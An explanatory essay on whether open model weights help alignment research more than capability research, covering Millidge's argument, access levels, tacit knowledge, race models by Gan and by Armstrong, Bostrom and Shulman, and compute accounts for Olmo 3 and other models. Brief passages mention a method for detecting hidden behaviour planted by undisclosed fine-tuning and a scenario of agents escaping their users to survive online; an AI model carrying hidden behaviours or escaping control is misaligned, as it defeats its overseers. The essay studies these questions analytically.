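# How capability research and alignment research differ in openness, tacit knowledge and economic incentives

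## The claimed difference and the terms needed to test it

Capability research makes AI systems better at tasks in general, or able to do them more cheaply. Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers and users intend, and to check whether they do. The same people often do both, and one result can contribute to both. The two kinds of work may still depend on different things, such as money, private know-how or access to other people's models. Access has become a policy question because a company that trains a model can publish it for anyone to download or keep it on its own servers.

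In November 2023 Beren Millidge, a machine-learning researcher who has worked in both fields, argued on his blog that restricting the publication of models slows alignment research more than capability research. He was disputing a view he believed was common among alignment researchers, that publishing models does net harm. His argument depends on separate claims about incentives, know-how and access.

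### One project of each kind

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The transformer, the standard design, stores data on every earlier token in a "KV cache", which grows with the length of the text. A recurrent neural network (RNN) compresses earlier tokens into a memory of fixed size and loses detail. Zyphra's *Hybrid Associative Memories* (2026), by Leon Lufkin, Tomás Figliolia, Millidge and Kamesh Krishnamurthy, combines the two designs by caching only the tokens that the RNN fails to predict. Zyphra, where Millidge is chief scientist, reports strong performance relative to the transformer at a fraction of the cache size. This is capability research, in which researchers test a design like this by training new models and use other people's finished models mainly for comparison.

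*Watch the Weights* (2025) is an alignment project about a public model that someone has trained further on undisclosed data and passed on, and that may now contain a behaviour nobody else knows to look for. The paper's method, Weight-Watch, compares the model's weights before and after the extra training, and uses the difference to reveal hidden capabilities and to monitor and control the model. The method doesn't need the training data, but it needs both sets of weights, so someone who can only send the model questions cannot compute the difference.

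This pair fits Millidge's claim well, but other pairs would fit it less closely. For example, some alignment researchers only write prompts and read the replies, and some capability researchers start from a downloaded model and modify it.

### What is inside a model, and who can reach it

Weights are the numbers that a model acquires in training. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes them as the parameters that define a model's behaviour, and so as a record of what the model has learned. In a simplified layer of a network, the calculation is

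h = f(Wx)

where x is the input to the layer, W the weights, f a fixed function and h the result, which researchers call the activations. The weights stay the same whatever the user types. The activations change with every input. Weights and activations together make up the model internals.

Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on new examples, which changes its weights from W to a slightly different W′. Weight-Watch works on the difference W′ − W.

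Most people use a model only through an application programming interface (API), sending inputs to the owner's servers and receiving outputs. Some owners also offer fine-tuning through the API, so that a customer can upload examples and get a modified model without holding its weights. A developer can also train a second model on API outputs, a practice known as distillation, which matters for capability research.

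Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, distinguished six levels of access to a model: fully closed, gradual or staged access, hosted access, cloud-based or API access, downloadable, and fully open. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) calls the choice between open and closed a false dichotomy, and adds that "downloadable" covers many cases, since a developer may publish the weights and architecture and withhold the rest. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) collects other schemes, which give a model a score or track each component separately. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) gives examples of the more closed levels, including Google's Flamingo, which outsiders could not use at all, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which they could use through an API. Four levels are enough to test Millidge's argument.

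| Level | What an outsider gets | What the outsider lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing | The model itself |
| API access | Outputs, sometimes a fine-tuning service | Weights, activations, training data, code |
| Open-weight | Weights that anyone may download, run and alter | Often the training data and training code |
| Fully open | Weights, training data and code, usually also checkpoints (copies saved during training) | The developers' unwritten know-how |

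Companies use the word "open" for both open-weight and fully open models, so the difference is easy to overlook. James Landay of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI calls publishing only the weights "open distribution". In Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (2026), he gives examples of research that weights alone do not permit: studying how training data shapes a model's cultural assumptions, auditing how fairly the model represents different populations, and testing new architectures at the scale where new behaviour appears. The first two are close to alignment research and the third is capability research, so a developer who withholds data and code hinders some research of both kinds.

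Even a fully open release leaves out tacit knowledge, which is know-how that a written description cannot fully convey. The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". People ride bicycles and recognise faces, for example, without being able to state the rules they follow. In model training, tacit knowledge might include a sense of which results from small experiments will hold in a large one. It differs from a company's secrets, which can be written down and used by anyone who obtains a copy. Tacit knowledge spreads mostly when people change jobs or work side by side. Millidge refers to the "tacit knowledge of employees" without making this distinction, and he may well mean both.

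### Millidge's argument

In order, the argument runs as follows.

1. Companies have direct economic incentives to train large models, and these incentives "do not exist so much for alignment".
2. Much capability work consists of gathering datasets or testing architectures. A closed company can do this from published papers, including papers on other closed models, and from what its employees know.
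3. API access is often enough to build an AI product, so those who build products seldom need model internals.
4. Alignment research usually does need internals. Interpretability, the study of what a network computes inside, needs them almost by definition. Most other alignment techniques need weights to fine-tune or activations to edit while the model runs.
5. Restricting open models therefore slows alignment research more than capability research.

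A ban on publishing model weights hurts alignment only if much of the useful work happens outside the companies that hold them, because alignment researchers at a closed company already have its weights and would lose little directly. Millidge claims earlier in the post that much of the work does happen outside. He estimates that even the largest laboratories had interpretability and alignment teams of probably no more than 50 people each, a few hundred in total, against a far larger number of academics and hobbyists. He grants that laboratory staff contribute more per head, but he thinks their projects resemble one another because they work in large teams and follow each other closely, while unconnected doctoral students explore a wider range of ideas. His argument rests on the view that alignment will be solved by a long accumulation of practical tinkering, and probably not by a theoretical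 breakthrough. For a reader who expects a breakthrough, the number of people who can tinker matters less.

Millidge illustrates the point by imagining a ban on open releases from 2019 onwards. BERT, an early language model from Google, would have been the last large one available, without GPT-2, Llama or the image generator Stable Diffusion. He thinks some interpretability work would still have been done on BERT and on image classifiers, but almost all the later interpretability work on language models would not have happened. The burst of outside experiments in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses people's ratings of a model's answers to train it further, would also have been lost. These claims are hypothetical, and he does not estimate how much work the laboratories would have done in its place.

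He also attached a condition. His opinion holds as long as open models trail the leading laboratories "by a significant margin". He put no figure on the margin, which Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* now estimates at about six months. Two situations would change his mind:

- open models push the capability frontier themselves and outcompete those of the leading laboratories;
- open-source developers release code for capable agents that can escape their users and survive independently on the internet.

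Two of the objections that Millidge answers bear on relative speed. One is that open models draw more people into machine learning and make capability research easier. He accepts that this happens but thinks critics overestimate it relative to the gain for alignment. The other is that a small, old model such as GPT-2 might be enough for solving alignment, in which case further releases would add little. He doubts this but gives no argument. He also holds that the language models of 2023 posed no existential risk and that ordinary law could handle their misuse. That view supports his verdict that open releases had been good for humanity on balance, but the claim about relative speed doesn't depend on it.

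Millidge has a stake in this question. According to his CV, Zyphra was founded in July 2023, four months before the post, and his website describes it as "an open superintelligence company". He had also been a co-founder of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, for part of that year.

### Training methods and finished models

A discussion on LessWrong, a web forum where many alignment researchers write, supports the same conclusion with a different argument. In *d0themath's shortform*, the user d0themath asked whether releasing weights brings advanced AI nearer, given that Meta and xAI had, to his knowledge, revealed no interesting training insights along with theirs. A comment in the thread said that capability researchers ask how to train a better model, while safety researchers, at present, mostly ask how to verify the properties of an existing one. Published weights are the end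 product of training, so they give safety researchers the object they study but reveal little about training methods to capability researchers. Astral Codex Ten similarly argues that people with open weights can use the model but cannot improve it as a leading laboratory could.

This version does not depend on who pays for what, so in that respect it is more robust than Millidge's. A fully open release includes the training data and code, and so reveals the method. If the argument is right, the case for publishing weights is therefore stronger than the case for publishing everything, a conclusion advocates of openness may not welcome. Some alignment questions, such as how a behaviour arose in training, still require the data and code.

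Others in the thread disagreed, arguing that a finished model is also a starting point for capability work if the remaining task is to find the right scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and act in many steps. Cheap access to weights would then let far more people search for that scaffolding. Another participant wrongly cited LoRA, a fine-tuning method that takes little compute, as a product of the release of Stable Diffusion. LoRA is older, but image-makers adopted it widely after the release.

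d0themath himself raised a more awkward objection. Elsewhere on the same page, he predicted that current interpretability work will do "far more for capabilities than alignment". He reasoned that researchers who search a network for whatever is easy to understand will learn why a model performs badly, which helps them fix it, long before they learn what it values. He pointed to a paper that used interpretability findings to improve model capabilities, and said that he knew of none that used them to make a model safer. If he is right, access to a model's internals can be indispensable to alignment researchers and still speed up capabilities more than alignment.

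### What would count for or against each premise

Economists have a standard reason to expect too little alignment research. Part of its benefit is a spillover, which goes to people who did not pay for the work, and part of the harm from a badly aligned model is an externality, which falls on people other than the decision-maker. Economists can use formal models to work out what follows from these assumptions, but testing them requires evidence on budgets, staffing and sales. A series of cases in which better alignment brought in customers would be strong evidence against them. The result will depend on how broadly "alignment" is defined. The *Report of the 1st Workshop on Generative AI and Law* (2023) uses the word for the further tuning of a model until its outputs fit the developer's policy, and much of that is ordinary product development. A company may have much less to gain from searching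 for hidden behaviour that no customer has noticed.

If private know-how matters, outsiders who follow a published recipe with the same computing power should fall short of the company's own results. Another sign would be a large gap between R&D compute, meaning all the computing a company uses for research and training, and the share used in the final training run, which produces the released model. The larger the gap, the more the company has learned from experiments that outsiders never see. But the premise also assumes that closed companies read published papers, and there would be fewer of these if every company closed. Landay, in the Stanford HAI article, says that nearly every major architectural advance in modern AI came from published research. Publication records can show whether the supply of such research is shrinking. Some data-gathering is also public. NVIDIA's author page *Beren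 Millidge* lists a post on Zyda-2, an open dataset of five trillion tokens that Zyphra built.

The claim about products is the easiest to accept but matters least, because building a product on someone else's API brings in revenue but does not by itself make AI systems better at tasks in general. A better test is whether leading developers have improved their own models with techniques that others first developed on open weights. If they have done this often, it would mean that closure slows capability research too.

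The best evidence on the claim that alignment research needs access to model internals would come from experiments that give the same alignment question to researchers with different levels of access. Good results from prompts and outputs alone would weaken the claim. So would findings from small open models that fail to carry over to the most capable closed ones, since open weights would then give access to the wrong models. A company can also let selected outsiders work on its models' internals without publishing them. Where that works well, alignment research can need internals without needing open models.

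The conclusion is about how fast alignment research advances compared with capability research, and both sides have mostly offered impressions of this. d0themath proposes time as the common unit and complains that hardly anyone gives estimates in it. Suppose, for illustration, that an open release brings a given alignment result forward by six months and the next advance at the capability frontier by two months. Millidge would be right about that release even though it sped up capabilities. If the two figures were swapped, he would be wrong, even if the release had made many alignment papers possible.

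## What economic models predict about effort, disclosure and speed

Research produces information, which is hard to sell. Buyers cannot judge a finding's worth until they have seen it, and by then they no longer need to pay. Anyone who does pay can copy the finding and pass it on at almost no cost. Kenneth Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, therefore expected private companies to do less research than society would want. He also pointed out that research is risky, and that charging for a finding discourages some people from using it, even though their use would cost nothing. The San Francisco Fed's *Reasons for public support of research and development* (1998) describes other firms as "free-riding" on improvements that spill over from the firm that paid for them.

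Arrow thought the shortfall would be worst in basic research, whose results serve mainly as inputs to further research. A company usually profits from such work only if it can stop other firms from using the results. Richard Nelson, another economist, had already argued in 1959 that research advances fastest when results circulate freely, but that companies fund it only if they can capture the gains.

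### Secrecy and the two kinds of research

This argument applies to capability research as well as alignment research, so it cannot by itself explain why companies would neglect alignment. Capability research differs because companies can profit from keeping their findings secret. A company that discovers a cheaper way to train models can hide the method and sell a better product until its rivals catch up. Secrecy is imperfect, since, as Arrow noted, using a finding partly reveals it and employees carry knowledge to other firms, but it lets the company recover some of what it spent.

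The same is true of alignment findings that improve a product. A technique that lowers the chance of a catastrophe is different because it also benefits rivals and people who aren't the company's customers. Hiding the technique brings in no extra revenue and leaves rivals' models more dangerous. The theory therefore suggests that companies will spend too little on such techniques and have little reason to conceal them. Company accounts are better evidence than theory of how much companies actually spend.

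Secrecy also has costs for capability research. Arrow argued that researchers should choose each next step using all the information available, so restricting the flow makes invention less efficient overall. A company may also want to publish for its own reasons. Nick Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), lists several:

- Researchers want to build reputations, so they prefer employers who let them publish.
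- Copying takes time, which gives the originator a lead even after publication.
- A company may own something that the idea makes more valuable, as when a software firm gives away a program and sells support for it.

An AI developer with more chips than its rivals could profit even from ideas that everyone can read. Economic theory therefore predicts more secrecy about capabilities than about safety, but not complete secrecy.

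### A race between three laboratories

Arrow thought society needed more research. Research on advanced AI may also create danger, partly for people outside the company doing it. Li Gan's November 2026 working paper, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models laboratories that compete for commercial leadership while sharing the risk of catastrophe.

Each laboratory divides its computing power among customers (i), capability research (x) and safety research (s):

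i + x + s = 1

Gan uses "catastrophe" mainly to mean the result of misalignment, so his "safety research" is close to alignment research. At full speed, 45% of computing power goes to customers, 50% to capability research and 5% to safety. Total computing power, K, doubles every six months whatever the laboratory does.

Capability, F, runs from 0, a model that automates machine-learning engineering, to 1, a model that surpasses human scientists in every field. The time between these points is the takeoff period. In the calibrated model, capability grows at the rate

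dF/dt = φ(F) · √(xK)

where φ(F) is research productivity. It rises tenfold over the takeoff period, because better models help more with research. The square root means that four times the computing power only doubles the pace.

Safety knowledge, S, accumulates separately:

dS/dt = σ · y(s)

Here σ is what a month of safety research adds at the 5% share, and y(s) adjusts for other shares. Gan assumes that half of the learning at the 5% share needs no dedicated computing power.

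The hazard, λ, is the monthly rate of catastrophe if none has happened yet:

λ = [h(F) + k(F) · dF/dt] · e^(−S)

The term h(F) is the danger of using a model of capability F, and the term with k(F) is the danger of training a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows. Safety knowledge reduces both. A year of safety research at the 5% share cuts the hazard at every later capability level to about 36% of what it would have been. Adding up λ over the takeoff period gives the cumulative hazard H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H).

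A slower laboratory reaches each capability level with more safety knowledge, but it also spends longer exposed to the danger at that level. Delay lowers the total danger only if the extra knowledge outweighs the extra exposure, as it does in Gan's calibration. If safety research produced no knowledge (σ = 0), delay would raise the total danger at every research share, so the case for going slowly depends on alignment research making progress in the meantime.

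The laboratories still go faster than is best for them as a group. A catastrophe at any one of them destroys the future profits of all three, but a laboratory that speeds up considers only the threat to its own profits, which is a third of the industry's expected loss. It keeps the whole benefit of arriving earlier and improves its chance of winning the commercial prize. In the calibration, a one-year head start multiplies its odds against a rival by 2.5.

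Gan expresses this as a hurdle, meaning the cut in cumulative hazard that one more month of delay must bring before a laboratory accepts it. For N laboratories the hurdles are

- under a common rule: r
- in a race: N·r + κ(N − 1)π

where r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how strongly a head start improves the odds, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. With three laboratories, r = 0.25%, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, the hurdle is 0.25% a month under a common rule and about 8.3% in a race. The contest for the prize supplies 7.5 points of that.

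| Situation | Share of computing power for capability research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three laboratories, but speed does not affect who wins the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| One common rule sets the share for all | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

These numbers describe a scenario and are not estimates. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% as inputs from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He then chose κ so that racing laboratories would spend the 50% he had already assumed. The model is therefore not evidence that laboratories race this hard, but it shows how much the contest must matter to them if they do.

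The model's figure of 69 months depends on those inputs. It also requires computing power to keep doubling every six months for almost six years, a nearly 3,000-fold increase, while the laboratories spend almost nothing on better models. Investors might not fund that. Gan lists the assumption about computing power among the model's limits. He also leaves out the benefits to customers and the harm to everyone other than the laboratories, so 69 months is the best pace for the laboratories as a group, but not necessarily for society.

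The finding that the common rule reduces risk is more robust than the estimate of how much it does so. When Gan lowers the assumed full-speed risk from 75% to 25%, the rule still reduces the risk, to about 4%. But if the full-speed takeoff lasts less than about 13 months, no value of κ makes laboratories settle on the 50% share.

### Immediate publication of every capability finding

Next, Gan supposes that every laboratory publishes each capability finding immediately. He calls this "open source", but it involves sharing much more than weights.

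All the laboratories then work from one shared frontier. If one does more capability research, they all arrive earlier by the same amount, so speed no longer improves any laboratory's chance of the prize. The extra research also raises the hazard they all face, in the same proportion as it speeds their arrival. Each laboratory therefore weighs the hazard against the time saved exactly as it would under a common rule. The hurdle falls from 8.3% to 0.25% a month, and the laboratories slow to the coordinated pace.

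In Gan's model, publication removes the private reward for capability research. This is a benefit because the reward pushes laboratories to take risks at one another's expense. Arrow saw the loss of reward as a drawback because he was considering research that society wanted.

Gan names three things that break the result:

- **Delayed release.** A laboratory that publishes late keeps a head start for the length of the delay. With his value of κ, a six-month head start would multiply its odds against a rival by about 1.6.
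- **Private research.** Laboratories that keep some findings to themselves can get ahead again, so they have a reason to speed up.
- **Foreign rivals.** Published findings also reach laboratories abroad, which the model leaves out.

Real companies would meet all three conditions. Partial publication could even be worse than secrecy, because laboratories would still race and could build on some of each other's findings. It might also bring more competitors to the frontier. In the calibration with private findings, laboratories put 11% of their computing power into capability research when there are two of them, 50% when there are three, and 95%, the most the model allows, when there are four. The model therefore supports a claim about complete disclosure across the industry, but it gives little guidance on what happens when one developer publishes one set of weights.

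### Races in which openness adds danger

An older model, from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), supports the opposite conclusion. In it, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. Its project succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in disaster. Enmity, e, measures how much a team minds losing to another. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

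If none of the n teams knows any team's capability, including its own, each chooses a safety level of s = μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1. When μ = 1 and e = 1, the probability of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five, because each team in the larger race has a smaller chance of winning and so less to lose by reducing safety.

If every team knows the others' capabilities, the leader can be exactly as careful as its lead permits. With a lead of Δ over the second team, it chooses s = Δ/e, again up to 1. Averaged over all possible leads, the probability of disaster with two teams rises from 50% to 67%. Halving the enmity lowers it to 42%. Armstrong and colleagues therefore recommend building trust between teams, and mention sharing discoveries as one way to do so.

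The information in this model is about how far each team has got, which is different from openness about methods. But publishing methods would tend to shrink Δ, and a leader with almost no lead takes almost no precautions. Bostrom develops this worry in his own paper, arguing that if everyone has the same algorithms, more developers will be near the front, and the remaining differences between them will come from computing power and data. If a control method needs six months of work after the rest of a system is finished, a developer with a year's lead can do that work and stay ahead, while one with a month's lead would have to give up first place. A close race also discourages safety measures that make a system slower or less capable.

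Near-equality makes laboratories reckless in Bostrom's older model and patient in Gan's because the models differ in what laboratories can still compete over after publication. Gan holds safety effort constant and lets laboratories compete only through capability research, so once they share all of it, none can get ahead. In Bostrom's model, a team with no advantage in capability can still win by being less careful. In practice, laboratories could still compete on chips, private data and the time they spend on safety checks, so Bostrom's assumptions are more realistic for AI companies today.

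Bostrom considers sharing safety techniques clearly good if it does not reveal too much else. He thinks that openness years before the critical stage may do little harm, since the information would have spread by then anyway. A single laboratory that publishes more than its commercial interest requires would plausibly speed up AI progress. He finds the effect on speed ambiguous if a rule forces all developers to be more open, because the rule could reduce investment in research.

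### A test for relative speed

None of these models isolates Millidge's question of whether a release helps alignment research more than capability research, but a short calculation gives a test for it.

Suppose that alignment research produces a units of useful work a year, and that T years remain until models reach some capability level by which the work must be ready. By then it will have produced A = aT units. Now a developer releases a model. The release multiplies the speed of alignment research by 1 + α and the speed of capability research by 1 + γ. The threshold arrives after T/(1 + γ) years, and the total becomes

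A′ = a(1 + α) · T/(1 + γ) = A · (1 + α)/(1 + γ)

This is larger than A exactly when α is larger than γ.

In an invented example, alignment research produces 10 units a year and the threshold is five years away, for a total of 50 units. A release speeds up alignment research by 20% and capability research by 5%. Alignment research then produces 12 units a year for 4.76 years, or about 57 units. If the percentages were reversed, the total would be about 44.

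Both percentages refer to all the work in a field, including work inside companies. Suppose outsiders do half of all alignment research and the release raises their output by 40%. Then α is 20%. If outsiders do only an eighth of capability research, the same 40% boost gives a γ of 5%. Millidge's claim could therefore hold because outsiders do a larger share of alignment research than of capability research, or because having the weights helps them more with alignment research. Counting the papers that a release made possible doesn't establish either explanation, because a small percentage of a large field can be a lot of work.

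Bostrom has arguments on both sides. He expected safety research to be fairly open already, so it would gain less than other AI research from greater openness, which would make α smaller than γ. But this argument concerns access to other people's findings, while Millidge's concerns access to models. A safety researcher who can read every paper may still have no model to test ideas on. On the other side, Bostrom suggested that outsiders might help more with safety, because developers get less objective feedback about whether a system is safe than about what it can do, and so can fool themselves more easily, and because outsiders may care more about a public good. He offered both points as possibilities, without data.

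The simple test assumes that alignment research proceeds at a steady speed. Bostrom thought in 2017 that the safety field was probably growing faster than the capability field. If the number of alignment researchers grows steadily, the last months before the threshold are the most productive, so losing them means losing the most research. In the invented example, with growth of 20% a year, α would have to exceed about 7.6% rather than 5% for the release to help. The original rule holds again if the growth comes entirely from stronger models assisting the researchers, because those models also arrive sooner when the threshold approaches faster.

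Progress in alignment can also make companies go faster. In one of Gan's calculations, making safety research 25% more productive would lower the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 63% if laboratories kept the same pace. But the racing laboratories respond by raising capability research from 50% to 61% of their computing power, so the risk falls only to 66%. A release that helps alignment research could therefore raise γ as well as α, even if it taught capability researchers nothing.

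### Work that has to happen in sequence

Adding up units of alignment work treats them as interchangeable. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, objects that some of the work is serial, meaning each step depends on the one before, so extra people cannot speed it up. In his illustration, aligning an advanced AI takes 1,000 person-years. People can do 900 of these in parallel, in five-year pieces. The other 100 consist of four tasks that each take 25 years. If advanced AI is 26 years away, anything that brings it two years closer is fatal because it leaves only 24 years for the 25-year tasks, even if researchers complete all 900 of the parallel person-years in exchange.

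The invented release above has the same problem. Suppose one necessary task takes 4.9 years. Without the release, researchers finish it shortly before the five-year threshold. With the release, the threshold arrives after 4.76 years, so they finish about seven weeks late, even though total output has risen from 50 units to 57. The release would have to speed up this task by about 3% for researchers to finish in time.

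Soares thinks that observing how existing systems behave is the most parallel kind of alignment work, and that developing the right theoretical concepts is the most serial. He points to cases in mathematics and physics where a field needed a new generation of researchers, trained in an imperfect framework, before anyone found a better one. Open weights mainly help people who experiment on existing models, so on his view releasing them adds to the work that was already easiest to scale up. Bostrom suggests in a note that safety research may benefit less than capability research from the contributors that openness brings in, if it is harder to divide among many people.

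This is a serious objection to Millidge's conclusion, but it is weaker if alignment comes from practical tinkering, as he expects, because most of that work can happen in parallel. Soares chose the figures in his illustration to make the logic clear, so they are not evidence of how much alignment work is serial.

Stronger models may weaken Soares's objection by shortening the serial steps in alignment research. A model that can test a hypothesis or search for a proof in an hour could speed up work that takes a person months. Gan's general equations allow for this by letting the productivity of safety research, σ, vary with capability, but his calibration holds σ constant, so the 18-month and 69-month scenarios leave out any such speedup. Attracting more talented people and more money to alignment once dangerous systems are close would not answer the objection, because it would add researchers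 but no calendar time.

At full speed in Gan's calibration, capability takes about 15 months to reach the halfway point and only three more to reach the end. Three quarters of the cumulative hazard falls in those last three months. If the most useful assistants arrived only then, they would have to fit four years of serial work into three months, a sixteenfold speedup. They would also speed up capability research, whose productivity Gan already assumes will rise tenfold. The reply works better if useful assistants appear well before the dangerous stage, or if developers slow down once they have them.

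## Accounts and training reports: what each kind of research consumes

Companies seldom publish how they divide computing power between capability research and safety research. In Gan's calibration, a racing laboratory gives ten times as much to capability research, but Gan assumed those shares. For capability research, a few organisations have described whole projects in detail, and stock-exchange filings and press reports give rough totals for three companies. Less is published about alignment research, and most of it is headcounts, individual grants and a few statements about computing power.

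### A capability project from data to finished model

Two of the fullest records come from organisations that publish most of their work. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of fully open 7-billion- and 32-billion-parameter models from the Allen Institute for AI. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) covers SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model that fits on a phone.

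Developers usually start from a model design that already works, and so benefit from other people's debugging. The Qwen team, for example, built its first models on the architecture of Meta's Llama, and Kimi K2's developers started from the design of DeepSeek-V3. A published description can be enough to start from, which fits Millidge's claim that closed companies can work from papers.

The next step is to gather and filter text. The Olmo 3 team began with 252.6 billion web documents. Simple rules removed spam, adult sites, text in other languages and documents of unsuitable length, which left 38.8 billion. Deleting exact copies and near-copies left 9.7 billion. The team then sorted these into 24 topics and 20 quality levels.

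The team still had to decide how much of each kind of text to use. It trained many models of 30 million parameters, about a thousandth of the size of the largest Olmo 3 model, each on a different mixture. It used the results to fit a formula for each test task that predicted a model's score from its mixture, then searched for the mixture with the best predicted average. The supply of text limited the choice, because the team avoided repeating any source more than about four to seven times.

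Such small models answer many mathematics and coding questions no better than chance, so their raw scores are of little use for judging a data mixture. The team instead measured the probability a small model assigned to the correct answer, which improves well before the model can produce that answer. It ran the tests on 70 open-weight models from other developers to find out which tests were informative at which scale. It also used Google's open-weight Gemma 3 to find documents containing personal information. Millidge's argument leaves out this use of open weights, which helps capability research directly.

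Researchers test architecture in a similar way, using ablations, which are comparison runs that change one thing and hold everything else constant. Hugging Face's standard ablation trains a 1-billion-parameter model on 45 billion tokens, which takes about a day and a half on eight Nvidia H100 chips. Some questions needed larger tests. Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* compares two ways for a transformer to look up earlier text, using a 3-billion-parameter model and 100 billion tokens. The newer method performed as well as the standard one with a much smaller KV cache, so the team adopted it. Researchers can also use ablations to test the optimiser, the rule that adjusts the weights during training.

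Results from small runs do not always hold in large ones. In Hugging Face's experience, a change that hurts a small model can safely be ruled out for a large one, but a change that helps needs longer tests on models closer to the final size. Those tests can be too expensive. The developers of Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters, tested some of their choices on a model with 3 billion. The SmolLM3 team tested carefully but still ran into an unexpected scaling problem, and had to restart the main run after 1 trillion of the planned 11 trillion tokens.

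The main run is comparatively simple to describe. SmolLM3 took 30 days on 384 chips. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model took about 47 days, mostly on 1,024 chips. That time includes a shorter mid-training stage on selected mathematics, code and question-answering data.

Post-training then turns the result into a usable assistant or reasoning model. The Olmo 3 team trained the model first on example answers, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally by reinforcement learning on tasks including mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. This took about nine more days. Ettinger and colleagues say that theory offers less guidance here than in earlier stages, so the team ran each post-training stage several times with different settings. They put the cost of the whole 56 days at $2.75 million, assuming $2 per chip-hour, and note that developers often publish a single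 figure like this, such as $5.576 million for DeepSeek-V3.

### Experiments and the final run

The $2.75 million leaves out most of the research that produced the recipe. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) reports that all the computing for Olmo 3 took 8.34 million GPU hours, where one GPU hour is one chip working for one hour. The final runs for all the models in the family used 1.49 million of these, or 17.8%. At $2 an hour, that is about $3 million out of nearly $17 million.

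| Stage of Olmo 3 | Total GPU hours | Share spent on experiments and failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 4.07 million | 68.5% |
| Mid-training and data mixing | 2.48 million | 97.5% |
| Training on example answers | 0.30 million | 92.9% |
| Training on preferred answers | 0.07 million | 97.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.41 million | 91.8% |

Generating artificial training data took another 4.9 million GPU hours on a different type of chip. Morrison and colleagues leave these hours out of the percentages.

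The share of computing power used for experiments varies a great deal between projects. SmolLM3's main run used 276,480 GPU hours, while ablations and debugging used 161,280, only 37% of the total. But that tally covers pretraining and mid-training, not post-training, and the team already had a working recipe from an earlier model. Moshi, a model from the French laboratory Kyutai that holds spoken conversations in real time, is at the other extreme. López-Rauhut, Landrieu and colleagues (2026), in *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research*, had access to the logs of 3,534 training runs. Final training took less than 4% of the computing power, while failed runs and debugging took almost 14%.

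Novelty explains much of the difference. Developing Moshi's fairly ordinary text model took about 6.5 times as much computing as the model's final run. For the new speech model, the ratio was about 40. Frontier companies try more new things than the companies that follow them, so they probably need more experiments per released model.

Most of Moshi's experiments used little computing power, while 13% of the runs used nearly 89% of the total. An outside group could therefore afford to repeat most of the experiments, but not the large ones, which are the better guide to how a full-sized model will behave.

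### The accounts of three companies

OpenAI has not published an account like these, but its total spending allows a rough estimate. Denain and Wu (2026) compared OpenAI with two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their R&D compute spending when they went public in January 2026. They wrote the comparison, *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, for Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI.

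| Company | Period | R&D compute spending | Share for final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

Because a company pays for a model's training some months before release, Denain and Wu matched each spending period with the models that came out one quarter later. They then estimated the cost of those models' final runs:

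cost = operations ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price

Here "operations" is the number of calculations in the run, and "peak speed" is the most calculations one chip can do in a second. "Utilisation" is the fraction of that speed the run achieves, and "price" is what one chip costs to rent for an hour. The 3,600 converts seconds to hours.

Take a run of 3 × 10^24 operations on chips with a peak speed of 9.89 × 10^14 a second, at 25% utilisation and $2 an hour. In an hour, each chip completes

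9.89 × 10^14 × 0.25 × 3,600 ≈ 8.9 × 10^17 operations

so the run takes about 3.37 million chip-hours and costs about $6.7 million.

The estimates depend heavily on the assumptions. For pretraining, Denain and Wu consider utilisation between 15% and 35% plausible, and prices between $1.50 and $3. Across those ranges, the estimated cost of the same run varies from $3.6 million to nearly $17 million. Reinforcement learning uses chips less efficiently, but the article gives inconsistent ranges for its utilisation, 5% to 20% in the main text and 1% to 10% in the appendix. The number of operations is also uncertain for some models. MiniMax's share depends a lot on one product, Hailuo 02, which could have cost between $5 million and $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, the company's share falls to about 12%. Z.ai's R&D figure covers only computing services bought from others, so the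 true share for its final runs may be lower than 12.3%.

OpenAI's figure is the least direct of the three. Epoch AI took the total from press reports about documents that OpenAI had shown to investors, which relied on projections for the last quarter of 2024. The reported figures were $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, but OpenAI was spreading its research costs over several years. Epoch assumed two years, and therefore counted $2 billion. The largest final run was GPT-4.5's, for which Epoch assumed 40,000 to 100,000 chips, 90 to 165 days and $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The run cost about $130 million if all three are at the low end and about $1.2 billion if all are at the high end, so the decimal in "9.6%" means little. Even $1.2 billion would be less than a quarter of the total, so the finding that final runs took a minority of the money is fairly safe.

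For all three companies, the shares describe spending rather than calculations performed. Experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so their share of the calculations would be smaller than their share of the spending. Besides experiments, the remainder at each company includes artificial training data, models that the company never released and presumably any computing for alignment research.

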